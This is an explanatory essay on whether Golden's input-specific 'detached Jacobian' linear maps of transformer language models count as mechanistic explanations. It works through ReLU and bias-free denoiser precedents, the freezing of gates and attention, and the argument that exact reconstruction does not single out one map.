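# Does an input-specific linear equivalent of a neural network count as a mechanistic explanation?

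## Language models, linear maps and the question of explanation

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or word fragment) that might come next. It computes these probabilities in many steps of arithmetic, using billions of learned numbers, and researchers who want to know why a model gave a particular answer have looked for simpler descriptions of those steps. Golden (2025) offers one such description in *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*. For a given prompt, such as "The bridge out of Marin is the", Golden computes one matrix, or table of numbers, for each token in the prompt. Multiplying each token's numerical code by its matrix and adding the results gives the model's output, to within the computer's rounding error. Golden did this with openly available models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families, and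 concludes that modern language models "can be interpreted through equivalent linear representations".

Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from Meta, continues the prompt about the bridge with "most", while Qwen 3 14B, from Alibaba, continues it with "only". Each model has its own set of matrices that reproduces its word. These matrices hold only for that prompt. Changing a word in the prompt means running the model again and computing new ones. Does having both sets tell us why the models gave different words? Whether such a reconstruction explains the output depends on what the matrices are and on what an explanation has to do.

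### Vectors, matrices and derivatives

Neural networks work on lists of numbers, called vectors. A matrix turns one vector into another. Each entry of the new vector is a weighted sum of the entries of the old one, and each row of the matrix holds the weights for one sum. Functions of this kind are linear, which means that doubling the input doubles the output, and the output for the sum of two inputs is the sum of their separate outputs. The weights are the same for every input, so the matrix fully specifies the function.

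Most functions are nonlinear. The derivative of such a function gives the rate at which the output changes when the input changes by a very small amount. If $f(x) = x^2$, the derivative at $x = 3$ is 6, so raising the input from 3 to 3.01 raises the output from 9 to about 9.06. A function with many inputs and outputs has a derivative of each output with respect to each input, and the table of these derivatives is called the Jacobian. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the derivatives of a model's score for a word as the model's sensitivity to each element of the input. A linear function has the same Jacobian everywhere, namely its own matrix, while the Jacobian of a nonlinear function generally differs from point to point.

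### Inside a transformer

The models in Golden's study are transformers, a design that dates from 2017. A transformer first splits the text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary and looks up a vector, called an embedding, for each token. In Llama 3.2 3B, an embedding has 3,072 entries. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, which share a design but have different learned weights. Llama 3.2 3B has 28 layers, and the much larger GPT-3 has 96.

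A layer does not replace the vector at a token's position. It adds something to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream and think of it as a communication channel: the stream does no processing of its own, and all the layers read from it and write to it. In the notation of *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026), the step at layer $\ell$ is

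$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{MHA}} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{FFN}},$$

where $h$ is the vector in the stream at one position and the two added terms come from the layer's two parts, attention and a feed-forward network. After the last layer the model multiplies the final vector by one more matrix to get a score for every token in the vocabulary, and converts the scores into probabilities. Golden's matrices reproduce the vector from which those scores follow, the output embedding.

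Attention carries information from one position to another. Each layer contains several attention heads that work in parallel. At each position, a head compares the current vector with itself and with the vectors before it, and turns the comparisons into weights that add up to one. It then multiplies each of these vectors by a learned matrix and takes the weighted sum of the results. Elhage and colleagues point out that which tokens a head moves information from is separable from what information it moves. The learned matrix, which determines what information the head moves, is the same for every text, while the attention weights change with the prompt.

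The feed-forward network processes each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to the results and multiplies by a second matrix. In recent models this function is a gated activation, which multiplies a number by a factor that depends on the input. One example is $\text{Swish}(x) = x \cdot \text{sigmoid}(\beta x)$, where the sigmoid rises from 0 to 1. Swish leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings large negative ones close to zero. Llama 3 uses a variant that multiplies one set of weighted sums by gates computed from another set.

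Normalisation keeps the vectors in a steady range by dividing each one by a measure of its size. In many current models, this measure is the root mean square of the vector's entries. According to *Do LLMs "Feel"?* (2025), models commonly normalise the vector before attention and again before the feed-forward network.

Attention weights, gates and normalisation denominators each scale another quantity by an amount that depends on the input. Golden freezes these scaling factors at their values for one prompt, which makes the remaining computation linear.

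### One linear model and many

Linear models have long had a reputation for being easy to understand. Suppose a letting agent sets a flat's monthly rent at 400 euros, plus 12 for every square metre, minus 30 for every kilometre from the centre. A flat of 50 square metres, 4 kilometres from the centre, rents for 880 euros. Anyone can check the sum, see how much of it comes from the floor area, and work out how much ten more square metres would add.

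Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, give three reasons why a linear model is interpretable: its inputs are observed, the sign and size of each coefficient give the contribution of one input, and the contributions add up without interfering with one another. More recently, *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks* (2025) counts linear regression among the most interpretable techniques, and *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) classes linear models as interpretable because the magnitude and sign of a weight show what a feature contributes.

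Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, argues that linear models are not intrinsically interpretable, since a person cannot take in a sufficiently large one or step through its calculations in reasonable time. Lipton adds that the weights can be fragile. For example, the association between vaccination and flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes features for old age, infancy or weak immunity.

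Golden's maps are hard to interpret weight by weight, partly because they are so large. Each matrix for Llama 3.2 3B has 3,072 rows and 3,072 columns, or more than nine million entries, and an eight-token prompt needs eight such matrices. The inputs are also hard to interpret, since the 1,500th entry of an embedding has no obvious meaning, unlike an input such as floor area. Golden therefore bases the case for interpretability on the finding that a few directions account for most of what each matrix does, and that many of these directions lie close to the vectors of recognisable words, including "bridge" and "Marin" for the example prompt.

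The agent's formula also differs from Golden's maps in a way that would remain even if the matrices were tiny. Suppose each flat had its own rates per square metre and per kilometre. The rates for one flat would still add up to its rent, but a tenant could not use them to work out the rent of a larger flat, which would have different rates. The single formula is useful because it applies to every flat, an advantage that a collection of separate formulas lacks, however simple each of them is.

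Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola let the coefficients of a linear model depend on the input, so that the model becomes $f(x) = \theta(x)^\top x$. They observe that without further constraints the result is "surely no more interpretable than" any deep neural network, because whatever was hard to understand about the network is now in the rule that produces $\theta(x)$. They therefore train the network so that the coefficients barely change between neighbouring inputs and stay close to the derivatives of $f$. The model then has a linear form and also behaves like a linear model around each input.

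Golden works with finished models that were trained without such a constraint, and reports that the matrices change sharply a short distance from the input. By Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's standard, the maps look like a linear model but don't behave like one. Golden acknowledges the consequence, describing interpretability at scale as the "difficult but tractable problem of analyzing many equivalent linear systems". Reducing interpretability to that problem would be a real gain if the systems for different prompts had much in common, but otherwise the analyst would have to study a very large number of them separately.

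### Reproducing, predicting and describing

Three questions about an input-specific linear map are easy to confuse: whether it reproduces the network's output, whether it predicts the effects of changes, and whether it describes how the network works internally.

Reproduction is the easiest to check, and Golden's maps pass. To test it, one runs the model on a single prompt, multiplies the embeddings by the matrices and compares the results.

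A linear rule that reproduces a function's output at one input may not predict its output at others. In the earlier example $f(x) = x \cdot x$, freezing the first factor at 3 leaves the linear rule $3x$. At $x = 3$ the rule gives 9, which is correct, but at $x = 4$ it gives 12 when the correct answer is 16. The ordinary derivative at 3 is 6, which correctly gives the effect of a small change around 3 but does not reproduce the output, since 6 times 3 is 18, twice the actual value. So even in this simple case, the number that reproduces the output differs from the one that predicts small changes.

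For language models, the natural what-if questions are about words, such as what Llama would have put at the end of the sentence if the bridge had led out of Brooklyn. Applying the old matrices to the new embeddings may give the wrong answer. Computing new matrices would give the right one, but that requires running the model on the new sentence, which already produces the answer. *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (Golden, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, called the maps locally linear. The published version calls them pointwise linear, which is a better name because they are accurate at one input and not in the region around it. Golden argues that the region hardly matters, because a language model only ever receives the embeddings of actual tokens and never the points in between. This is a fair reply to worries about tiny changes to an embedding, but it does not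 resolve the Brooklyn question, because the changed sentence is also made of actual tokens.

Predicting a system's output is different from describing how it works. Two programs can both put names in alphabetical order, one by repeatedly swapping neighbours and the other by splitting the list into halves, sorting each and merging them. Either program can be used to predict the other's output for every list, but an account of how the first one works would be false of the second. A rough diagram of an engine, on the other hand, can be right about how the engine works but useless for calculating its speed precisely.

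*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* assesses a method from the AI company Anthropic for reading intermediate concepts out of a model. It separates techniques that find the variables a model uses from techniques that find the algorithm that computes them. In a comment on the review, Golden put the frozen map in the second group. Golden wrote that for certain networks the Jacobian shows, one input at a time, "exactly how the variable or representation is being computed", and that freezing extends the approach to language models.

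Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II*, warn against the Re-description Fallacy, the idea that restating what a model does in terms of next-token prediction or matrix multiplication can settle disputes about the causes of its behaviour. They argue that even a complete mathematical description of the network would, on its own, be useless for explaining what it does in a specific context. This objection does not automatically apply to Golden's maps, because Millière and Buckner have in mind descriptions that cover the whole network and are too complex to follow, whereas Golden's matrices belong to one specific context and have a structure that an analyst can study. But the maps still restate what the model does as matrix multiplication, so anyone who offers them as an explanation has to show that they do more than that.

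What more would be needed depends on the account of explanation. A mechanistic explanation identifies the parts of a system, what each part does, and how their organisation produces the behaviour. Under interventionism, which the philosopher James Woodward developed, one thing causes another if changing the first, with everything else held fixed, would change the second, and explaining an outcome means showing what would have happened had things been different. Research on neural networks often combines the two accounts, because researchers find out what a part does by changing it. Millière and Buckner describe an experiment in which a researcher runs a model on "The capital of France is", stores the values inside it, and then inserts one component's stored value while the model processes "The capital of Germany is". If the answer switches from Berlin to Paris, the researcher has evidence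 that the component carries information that helps to cause the answer.

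## How the linear map for one input is built

Golden's method extends an older result about simpler networks. In these networks, the Jacobian times the input already equals the output, so the analyst does not need to freeze anything.

### Networks with ReLU activations

The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, is an activation function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero: $\text{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$. Take a small network with two inputs, two ReLU units and one output:

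$$f(x_1, x_2) = 3\,\text{ReLU}(x_1 - 2x_2) + 2\,\text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2).$$

At the input (1, 2), the first unit receives −3 and outputs zero, while the second receives 3 and passes it on. The network's output is 6. With the first unit off, the network computes $2(x_1 + x_2)$, so its Jacobian is the row (2, 2). Multiplying this row by the input gives 2 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 6, which matches the network's output.

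The same row also gives the network's output at (1.1, 2), which is 6.2, and it works for every input that leaves the first unit off and the second on. At (3, 1) both units are on and the Jacobian is (5, −4), which gives the correct output of 11, whereas the old row would give 8. The network is therefore piecewise linear, meaning that its inputs divide into regions and one linear rule holds throughout each region.

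Wang, Mohamed and colleagues (2016), in *Analysis of Deep Neural Networks with the Extended Data Jacobian Matrix*, derive the result for networks of any depth. Each layer multiplies a vector by a weight matrix and applies ReLU to every entry. When ReLU turns an entry into zero, replacing the matching row of the weight matrix with zeros would have the same effect. For a given input $x$, one can therefore remove the ReLUs, put zeros in the rows of the inactive units and multiply the matrices together:

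$$f(x) = W_m \hat{W}_{m-1} \cdots \hat{W}_1\, x,$$

where the hats mark the matrices with zeroed rows. The Jacobian is the same product. By the chain rule, a network's Jacobian is the product of the derivatives of its steps, and the derivative of ReLU is 1 for an active unit and 0 for an inactive one. Differentiating thus puts zeros in exactly the same rows.

The result also covers convolution and pooling, two operations common in image networks. It does not cover activation functions such as the sigmoid, for which Wang and colleagues call the Jacobian only a linear approximation. Since each ReLU unit is either on or off, a network with $H$ of them has at most $2^H$ different matrices, however many layers it has. Some of the networks Wang and colleagues trained to recognise handwritten digits had 6,000 units, which puts the limit at $2^{6000}$, far too many matrices to list.

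Researchers collected the matrices for thousands of images and computed a score for how varied they were, with higher scores meaning more variety. On a standard set of small photographs, the score was 5.99 for a one-layer network and 21.40 for a four-layer network with the same number of hidden units. So a deeper network can need a more varied set of linear rules, even when each rule covers a whole region.

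### Biases and scaling

Most ReLU networks also add a learned constant, called a bias, at each layer. Mohan, Simoncelli and colleagues (2019), in *Robust and interpretable blind image denoising via bias-free convolutional neural networks*, studied networks that remove noise from photographs. They write the output for a noisy image $y$ as

$$f(y) = A_y\, y + b_y,$$

where $A_y$ is the Jacobian at $y$ and $b_y$ is the combined effect of all the biases. Suppose the second unit in the small network above added 1 to its input. The output at (1, 2) would then be 8, but the Jacobian would still be (2, 2) and would still give 6. The missing 2 is $b_y$. A function of this form is piecewise affine, and its Jacobian alone does not reproduce its output.

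Mohan and colleagues removed the biases for a practical reason. When they gave a standard network more noise than it was trained on, $b_y$ grew sharply and the results became much worse. A version without biases, trained only on noise with a standard deviation of up to 10 (on a brightness scale from 0 to 255), still matched the best existing methods at a standard deviation of 90.

Removing the biases also gives the network a useful property: multiplying the input by a positive number multiplies the output by the same number, as in a linear system. In symbols, $f(\alpha y) = \alpha f(y)$. The reason is that rescaling a vector does not change the sign of any entry, so every unit that was on stays on and every unit that was off stays off. Functions with this property are homogeneous of order 1, and for them the reconstruction takes one line to prove. Differentiating both sides with respect to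 $\alpha$ and setting $\alpha = 1$ gives

$$J(y)\, y = f(y),$$

where $J(y)$ is the Jacobian at $y$. The converse also holds: if the Jacobian times the input equals the output at every input, the function must be homogeneous of order 1.

These matrices are easier to read than Golden's because the inputs are pixels. Each row of $A_y$ contains the weights the network uses to average the noisy pixels into one clean pixel, and a researcher can display the row as a picture. Mohan and colleagues found that the weights spread over uniform areas of the photograph and stopped at edges, as in older hand-designed filters.

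Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*, break the same kind of matrix down into directions $e_k$, each with a factor $\lambda_k$:

$$f(y) = \lambda_1 (e_1^\top y)\, e_1 + \lambda_2 (e_2^\top y)\, e_2 + \cdots$$

Each $e_k^\top y$ measures how much of the image lies along one direction. Both the directions and the factors depend on the image. The network keeps the part along a direction when the factor is close to one and removes it when the factor is close to zero. Kadkhodaie and colleagues infer that small changes to the noisy image along a direction with a factor near zero do not affect the cleaned image. This inference answers a what-if question, and it is sound because the matrix is the network's true derivative, in addition to giving the output when multiplied by the image.

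Researchers still design denoisers this way. *Small, Bias-Free, Blind and Convolutional Denoiser* (2026) removes the biases from every stage of a more modern network and relies on the same scaling argument.

### Freezing the factors that change with the input

Transformers are not homogeneous of order 1, so multiplying the ordinary Jacobian by the input does not reproduce their output. Someone designing a denoiser can change the network so that the Jacobian does reproduce the output. Golden, who wanted to study existing language models, changed how the derivative is taken instead.

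The method relies on the fact that each nonlinear operation in these models has the form $A(x) \cdot x$, a multiplier that depends on the input times the input itself. ReLU has this form too, with a multiplier of 1 or 0. When $x$ is a single number, the product rule of calculus gives

$$\frac{d}{dx}\big[A(x)\,x\big] = A(x) + A'(x)\,x.$$

The first term, $A(x)$, is the slope the function would have if the multiplier were constant. The second comes from the change in the multiplier as $x$ changes. Multiplying the first term by $x$ already gives the output, $A(x)\,x$, so the reconstruction is wrong unless the second term is zero. It is zero for ReLU, because the multiplier stays at 1 or 0 except where the unit switches, but it generally isn't for the smooth gates in language models.

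Golden drops the second term by fixing the multiplier at $A(x^*)$, its value for the actual input $x^*$, and treating only the remaining $x$ as a variable. The derivative is then $A(x^*)$ alone, and multiplying it by $x^*$ gives the exact output. Doing this throughout a network produces a matrix called the detached Jacobian, written $J^+$.

A single Swish unit with $\beta = 1$ shows the difference. At $x = 1$ the sigmoid is 0.7311, so the output and the frozen slope are both 0.7311. The true slope is 0.7311 + 0.1966 = 0.9277, because raising $x$ also raises the sigmoid. Multiplying the input by the frozen slope gives the correct output, while using the true slope gives 0.9277, which is too high. The table adds two other inputs and a ReLU unit.

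| Unit | Input | Output | True slope | True slope × input | Frozen slope | Frozen slope × input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Swish | 1 | 0.7311 | 0.9277 | 0.9277 | 0.7311 | 0.7311 |
| Swish | 2 | 1.7616 | 1.0908 | 2.1816 | 0.8808 | 1.7616 |
| Swish | −1 | −0.2689 | 0.0723 | −0.0723 | 0.2689 | −0.2689 |

The frozen slope always reproduces the output, but it omits how the gate changes with the input. The detached Jacobian of a whole transformer likewise omits how the attention weights, gates and normalisation denominators change.

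Golden credits two precedents for freezing. Elhage and colleagues write the output of an attention head as $(A \otimes W_O W_V) \cdot x$, where $A$ is the table of attention weights, which mixes the positions, and $W_O W_V$ is a fixed matrix that acts on the vector at each position. Running an attention-only model once to record $A$, then holding $A$ constant, makes the next-token scores a linear function of the tokens in the prompt. Elhage and colleagues studied models with at most two layers and no feed-forward networks, and they set normalisation aside. The other precedent is code by Mohan and colleagues, which includes a normalisation layer that treats its denominator as a constant during differentiation.

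### From single operations to a whole transformer

Golden applies this treatment to each of the transformer's nonlinear operations in turn.

**Normalisation.** Golden writes this step as

$$\text{norm}(x) = \frac{x}{\sqrt{\text{var}(x^*)}},$$

where, for the root-mean-square version in Llama, $\text{var}$ is the average of the squared entries. Freezing the denominator turns the layer into multiplication by a constant. For example, the vector (3, 4) has a root mean square of 3.536, so the layer multiplies it by 1/3.536 = 0.2828 and outputs (0.849, 1.131). The ordinary Jacobian does very badly here. Stretching a vector does not change its normalised version, so the true derivative in the vector's own direction is zero, and multiplying the ordinary Jacobian by (3, 4) gives (0, 0).

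**Activation functions.** For Swish, the frozen factor is the sigmoid, as above. Golden treats GELU, the activation function in Gemma 3, in the same way: it is also $x$ times a smooth gate. The variant in Llama 3, SwiGLU, computes its gates by passing one set of weighted sums through Swish. The preprint gives the frozen form as

$$\text{SwiGLU}(x) = \text{Swish}(Wx^*) \otimes (Zx),$$

where $W$ and $Z$ are learned matrices and $\otimes$ means entry-by-entry multiplication. Golden freezes the whole Swish term here, including the $x$ inside it, and keeps only the $x$ in $Zx$ as a variable. Freezing $Zx^*$ and the sigmoid instead would reproduce the same output, generally with a different matrix.

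**Attention.** The vectors that a head compares are its queries ($Q$) and keys ($K$), and the function that turns the comparisons into weights is the softmax. With the weights frozen, the head becomes

$$\text{Attn}(x) = \left[\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)\right]_{Q=Q^*,\,K=K^*} \cdot W_V x,$$

where $d_k$ is the length of a key vector and $W_V$ is a learned matrix. If the weights for a two-token prompt are 0.8 and 0.2, the head multiplies the first vector by $0.8\,W_V$ and the second by $0.2\,W_V$. Changing the second word would generally change both weights, and so also the matrix for the first word.

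Once every operation is a matrix multiplication, the operations combine easily. Doing one after another means multiplying their matrices. Where a layer adds its result to the residual stream, the combined matrix is the layer's own matrix plus the identity matrix, which leaves a vector as it is. With several tokens, information from one embedding can reach the final position by many routes, and the matrices for all these routes add up to a single matrix for that token. The result is Golden's central formula:

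$$y^* = \sum_{i=0}^{k} J_i^+(x^*) \cdot x_i^*.$$

Here $y^*$ is the output embedding, $x_i^*$ is the embedding of token $i$, and $J_i^+(x^*)$ is that token's matrix. Each matrix multiplies only one embedding, but its entries depend on the whole prompt. In the preprint's example, Llama 3.2 3B starts from a beginning-of-text token and generates "The 201" in three steps. That first token has the same embedding at every step, but its matrix changes because the text after it grows.

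The formula has no constant term, so it requires a model whose linear layers have no biases, as is the case for many openly available models. Biases would leave a remainder, like $b_y$ in the denoisers. Elhage and colleagues mention a standard workaround, which is to add an entry that always equals one to the vectors and move the biases into the weights for that entry.

PyTorch, a programming library for neural networks, can compute a Jacobian automatically, and its detach operation treats a chosen quantity as a constant during that computation. Golden applies detach to the frozen factors, then uses PyTorch to compute the Jacobian. The method doesn't change the model's weights or output, and it requires no further training.

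### How accurate the reconstruction is and what it costs

The October 2025 version in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* demonstrates the method on Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models, the largest of which is Qwen 3 14B. An appendix adds Phi 4, OLMo 2, Mistral's Ministral and a Qwen model that DeepSeek adapted. Golden reports that the reconstruction agrees with the output to within $10^{-13}$ in double precision, which stores numbers to about 16 significant digits. The error relative to the size of the output is around $10^{-14}$. A tolerance of $10^{-13}$ is about 450 times the rounding unit of double precision (Golden's text gives the ratio as 50, apparently a slip). For the prompt about the bridge out of Marin, the ordinary Jacobian's reconstruction is far from the output.

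The preprint from May 2025 used lower precision and reported larger errors, around $10^{-6}$ in single precision and $10^{-3}$ in half precision. It also included a larger model, a compressed version of Llama 3.3 70B. We would expect errors to shrink this much with higher precision if rounding were their only source.

The agreement is good evidence that Golden's code handles every nonlinear operation in these models, since one overlooked gate or bias would have produced a visible error. It is not evidence about what the models have learned, because the algebra guarantees the same agreement for a transformer of the same design with random weights.

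Computing the full set of matrices for an eight-token prompt takes about 10 seconds for Llama 3.2 3B in single precision and about 20 seconds for Qwen 3 14B in double precision. Longer prompts need more matrices, and every new word in a generated text requires a new computation. For longer prompts, Golden uses Lanczos iteration, an approximate technique that finds only the directions a matrix amplifies most. With Gemma 3 4B, it finds the top 16 directions for prompts of up to 100 tokens. For the longest prompt Golden tried, which had just over 400 tokens, it found only the strongest direction for each token. Golden says this makes the reconstruction somewhat less accurate, so the near-exact figures apply only to the full matrices.

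### Piecewise, local and pointwise linearity

In the small ReLU network, moving from (1, 2) to (1.1, 2) left the matrix unchanged. In a Swish unit, any change in the input changes the frozen slope, which is 0.7311 at an input of 1 and 0.7503 at 1.1. Attention weights and normalisation denominators also vary smoothly with the input. Golden's maps are therefore pointwise linear, not piecewise linear.

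The preprint already stated that the model is not piecewise linear, so the published version changed only the term, from "locally linear" to "pointwise linear", and kept the same method.

The change matters because "locally linear" normally describes a matrix that is at least approximately correct near a point. A bias-free ReLU network meets this description exactly, and the ordinary Jacobian of any smooth function meets it approximately once the output at that point is added. The detached Jacobian generally doesn't meet it, because its slopes are not the true slopes. The preprint made this harder to see by also calling the ordinary Jacobian "a locally linear approximation", so the same phrase described both the true slope (0.9277) and the detached slope (0.7311) in the Swish example. It also stated several times that the frozen system has no higher-order terms, which are the corrections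 a derivative-based approximation needs away from the point. The published version omits these remarks. They were true of the frozen system but could suggest that the map stays accurate nearby, when it usually gets even the first-order change wrong.

In both versions, Golden cites Mohan and Kadkhodaie's work on denoisers for the idea that the rows of the matrices show which input features the model's final units are "selective and invariant" to. A unit is invariant to a feature if changing the feature leaves the unit's value the same. In a bias-free ReLU network, the matrix shows this for small changes because it is the true derivative. In a language model, the frozen matrix differs from the derivative, so a claim about invariance needs separate evidence, such as the result of changing the feature and running the model again.

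## Why exact reconstruction does not single out one map

Every function has an exact linear equivalent at any non-zero input, and anyone who knows the input and the output can write one down without knowing how the function works. Golden nevertheless presents exactness as an advantage, writing that the method "produces a more exact representation for interpretation than other methods".

### A matrix for any input and any output

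Suppose that a network receives a vector $x$, with at least one entry that is not zero, and outputs a vector $y$. The following matrix turns $x$ into $y$:

$$M = \frac{y\,x^\top}{\lVert x\rVert^2}$$

Here $x^\top$ is $x$ written as a row, and $\lVert x\rVert^2$ is the squared length of $x$, the sum of its squared entries. Since $x^\top x = \lVert x\rVert^2$, $Mx = y$. Every row of $M$ is a multiple of the same row, so $M$ is a rank-one matrix.

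The small ReLU network in the previous section turns (1, 2) into 6. The squared length of (1, 2) is 5, so $M$ is 6/5 times (1, 2), or (1.2, 2.4). Applying $M$ to the input gives 1.2 × 1 + 2.4 × 2 = 6. The network's Jacobian, (2, 2), also gives 6. At (1.1, 2), the Jacobian gives the correct output of 6.2, while $M$ gives 6.12.

The construction would work equally well for a lookup table that pairs each prompt with a word chosen by rolling dice. This leads to a short argument:

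1. For any non-zero input and any output, some matrix turns the input into the output exactly.
2. Every function therefore has an exact linear equivalent at each non-zero input, whether the function is a language model or a lookup table.
3. A property that every function has is not evidence that a particular function works in one way and not another.
4. So the existence of an exact linear equivalent is not evidence about how a language model produced its output.

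The conclusion is only about whether an exact map exists. A particular map may still carry information about the network, depending on how its entries were computed.

The same reasoning applies to the form $A(x) \cdot x$, which Golden describes as a property of transformer decoders. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) rewrites an activation function $g(z)$ as a frozen multiplier, $g(z)/z$, times $z$. Gated activations make this form easy to see, but the rewrite works whenever $z$ is not zero, even if the formula for $g$ contains no separate factor of $z$. For example, the sigmoid outputs 0.8808 at $z = 2$, which is 0.4404 times 2.

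Many linear maps also reconstruct the output exactly. For an eight-token prompt, such a map computes each entry of Llama 3.2 3B's output embedding as a weighted sum of 8 × 3,072 = 24,576 input numbers. Matching the output at one input puts only one equation on those weights, so an analyst could choose nearly all of them freely.

Some of these maps would look meaningful despite containing no information about the network's workings. One could give each of the eight tokens a rank-one matrix that produces an eighth of the output. The matrix for "bridge" would have one input direction, the embedding of "bridge", and one output direction, the model's output embedding. Decoding the two directions into words would give "bridge" and, for Llama, the predicted word "most". Golden finds both words by decoding the detached Jacobian, but the rank-one map would yield them too. Words that appear in further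 directions, such as "highway" and "coast" in the later layers of Qwen 3 14B, are better candidates for evidence, because the rank-one construction has no further directions.

### The reply that the map comes from the network

A defender of Golden's method can reply that the detached Jacobian is not arbitrary, because PyTorch computes it from the network's weights and its activations on that prompt. Two networks that give the same output for an input have the same rank-one matrix, but their detached Jacobians generally differ. For instance, the functions $2(x_1 + x_2)$ and $6x_1$ both give 6 at (1, 2), so both have the rank-one matrix (1.2, 2.4). Their Jacobians, (2, 2) and (6, 0), correctly show that only the first function depends on $x_2$.

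This reply is correct, but it relies on where the map came from rather than its accuracy. Checking the accuracy at more points inside the network would not change that. Golden's method also reproduces the output of every layer, and of the attention and feed-forward parts within each layer, but a chain of rank-one matrices, each turning one layer's output into the next, could do the same.

The way a map is constructed singles it out only if the network's weights and activations determine that construction. They do in a bias-free ReLU network, where the true derivative, applied to the input, reproduces the output. In a transformer, however, the analyst must first choose what to freeze.

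### Three exact maps for one product

The simplest case is a product of two inputs, $y = x_1 x_2$, at the point (2, 3), where $y = 6$. Freezing $x_2$ at 3 gives the linear rule $3x_1$, with coefficients (3, 0). Freezing $x_1$ at 2 gives $2x_2$, with coefficients (0, 2). Averaging the two rules gives a third, with coefficients (1.5, 1), and all three give 6 at this point.

| Rule | Coefficients | Result at (2, 3) | Share from $x_1$ | Share from $x_2$ | Result at (3, 3) | Result at (2, 4) |
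|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze $x_2$ | (3, 0) | 6 | 6 | 0 | 9 | 6 |
| Freeze $x_1$ | (0, 2) | 6 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| Split evenly | (1.5, 1) | 6 | 3 | 3 | 7.5 | 7 |
| True product | – | 6 | – | – | 9 | 8 |

All three rules are exact at (2, 3) and use only the function and the values of its inputs. Yet they give different predictions for raising $x_1$ to 3, and only the rule that freezes $x_2$ gives the correct answer, 9. They also differ on which input matters, since the first rule attributes the whole output to $x_1$ and the second attributes it all to $x_2$.

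No exact rule gives the correct effect of both inputs. That would require a coefficient of 3 for $x_1$ and 2 for $x_2$. This pair is the ordinary Jacobian, and at (2, 3) it gives 12, twice the actual output. The pairs that give 6 all have the form $(3t,\ 2(1-t))$ for some number $t$. The rank-one matrix, roughly (0.92, 1.38), is one of them, with $t = 4/13$. A test of exactness cannot distinguish it from the rules in the table.

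Control engineers have long dealt with the same ambiguity. To steer a nonlinear system, such as a robot arm, they can write the rate of change of its state $x$ as $A(x)x$ and apply methods for linear systems, recomputing the matrix $A(x)$ as the state changes. *The State-Dependent Riccati Equation in Nonlinear Optimal Control* (2025) notes that this form is not unique when the state has more than one dimension. *Optimal Regulation of Nonlinear Input-Affine Systems* (2025) reports that with several variables the resulting controller is only near-optimal, and that its performance depends on the form the engineer chose. The ambiguity arises when an operation combines several quantities. With a single variable the form is unique, so a lone Swish unit has only one exact slope at each non-zero input.

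### The product inside SwiGLU

SwiGLU is such an operation. Let $u = w \cdot x$ and $v = z \cdot x$ be the two weighted sums in one unit, where $w$ and $z$ are rows of the matrices $W$ and $Z$. The unit's output is

$$\text{Swish}(u)\, v = \text{sigmoid}(u)\, u\, v.$$

Freezing the sigmoid still leaves the product of $u$ and $v$. Golden freezes $u$ as well, but an analyst could freeze $v$ instead or split the product evenly.

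Suppose a unit has $u = 2$ and $v = 3$ and outputs 5.285. Golden's choice gives a coefficient of 0 for $u$ and 1.762 for $v$. Freezing $v$ instead gives 2.642 for $u$ and 0 for $v$, while the even split gives 1.321 and 0.881. Each pair of coefficients reproduces 5.285. If $u$ rose to 3 and $v$ stayed the same, the unit would output 8.573. The three maps predict 5.285, 7.927 and 6.606, in that order, all too low, partly because the sigmoid would also rise.

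The choice also affects which input features the unit seems to respond to. With Golden's choice, the unit's map is a multiple of the row $z$, and $w$ affects only its size and sign. Freezing $v$ instead makes the map a multiple of $w$. Golden interprets the rows of the detached Jacobian as the input features that the model's final units respond to, so those features depend partly on what Golden froze. Even with only one choice between $u$ and $v$ for each of the 28 layers in Llama 3.2 3B, there would be $2^{28}$, or about 268 million, ways to assemble an exact map.

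Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, freeze the attention weights, the normalisation denominators and the sigmoid in Llama 3.1 8B, much as Golden does, but they use the even split for the remaining product.

### Alignments and circuits that pass the same tests

Other kinds of explanation face a similar problem. Causal abstraction is a method for testing whether a network implements a particular algorithm. The researcher looks for an alignment map that translates the network's internal states into the algorithm's variables, then moves part of the internal state from one run to another, as in the experiment on the capitals of France and Germany. If the alignment is correct, the network's output should change in the same way as the algorithm's output does when the corresponding variable changes.

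Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that this test becomes trivial if the alignment map is unrestricted. With such a map, under certain conditions, any algorithm for a task aligns perfectly with any network that solves it. Two of the conditions are that different inputs produce different states in every layer, and that every layer has some state that leads to each possible output. The map can therefore, in effect, identify the input from the network's state, work out which output the algorithm requires, and select a new state that produces it, regardless of how the network computes its own output.

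The problem also appears in practice. In one task, a language model reads that Juana and Kristi found a mango and that Kristi gave it to someone, and has to complete the sentence with "Juana". The candidate algorithm checks the order of the names and picks the right one. Sutter and colleagues used flexible nonlinear alignment maps to match this algorithm perfectly to language models whose weights were still random. They also matched it to small trained models that could not do the task. Linear alignment maps came close to a perfect score only when the model had finished training.

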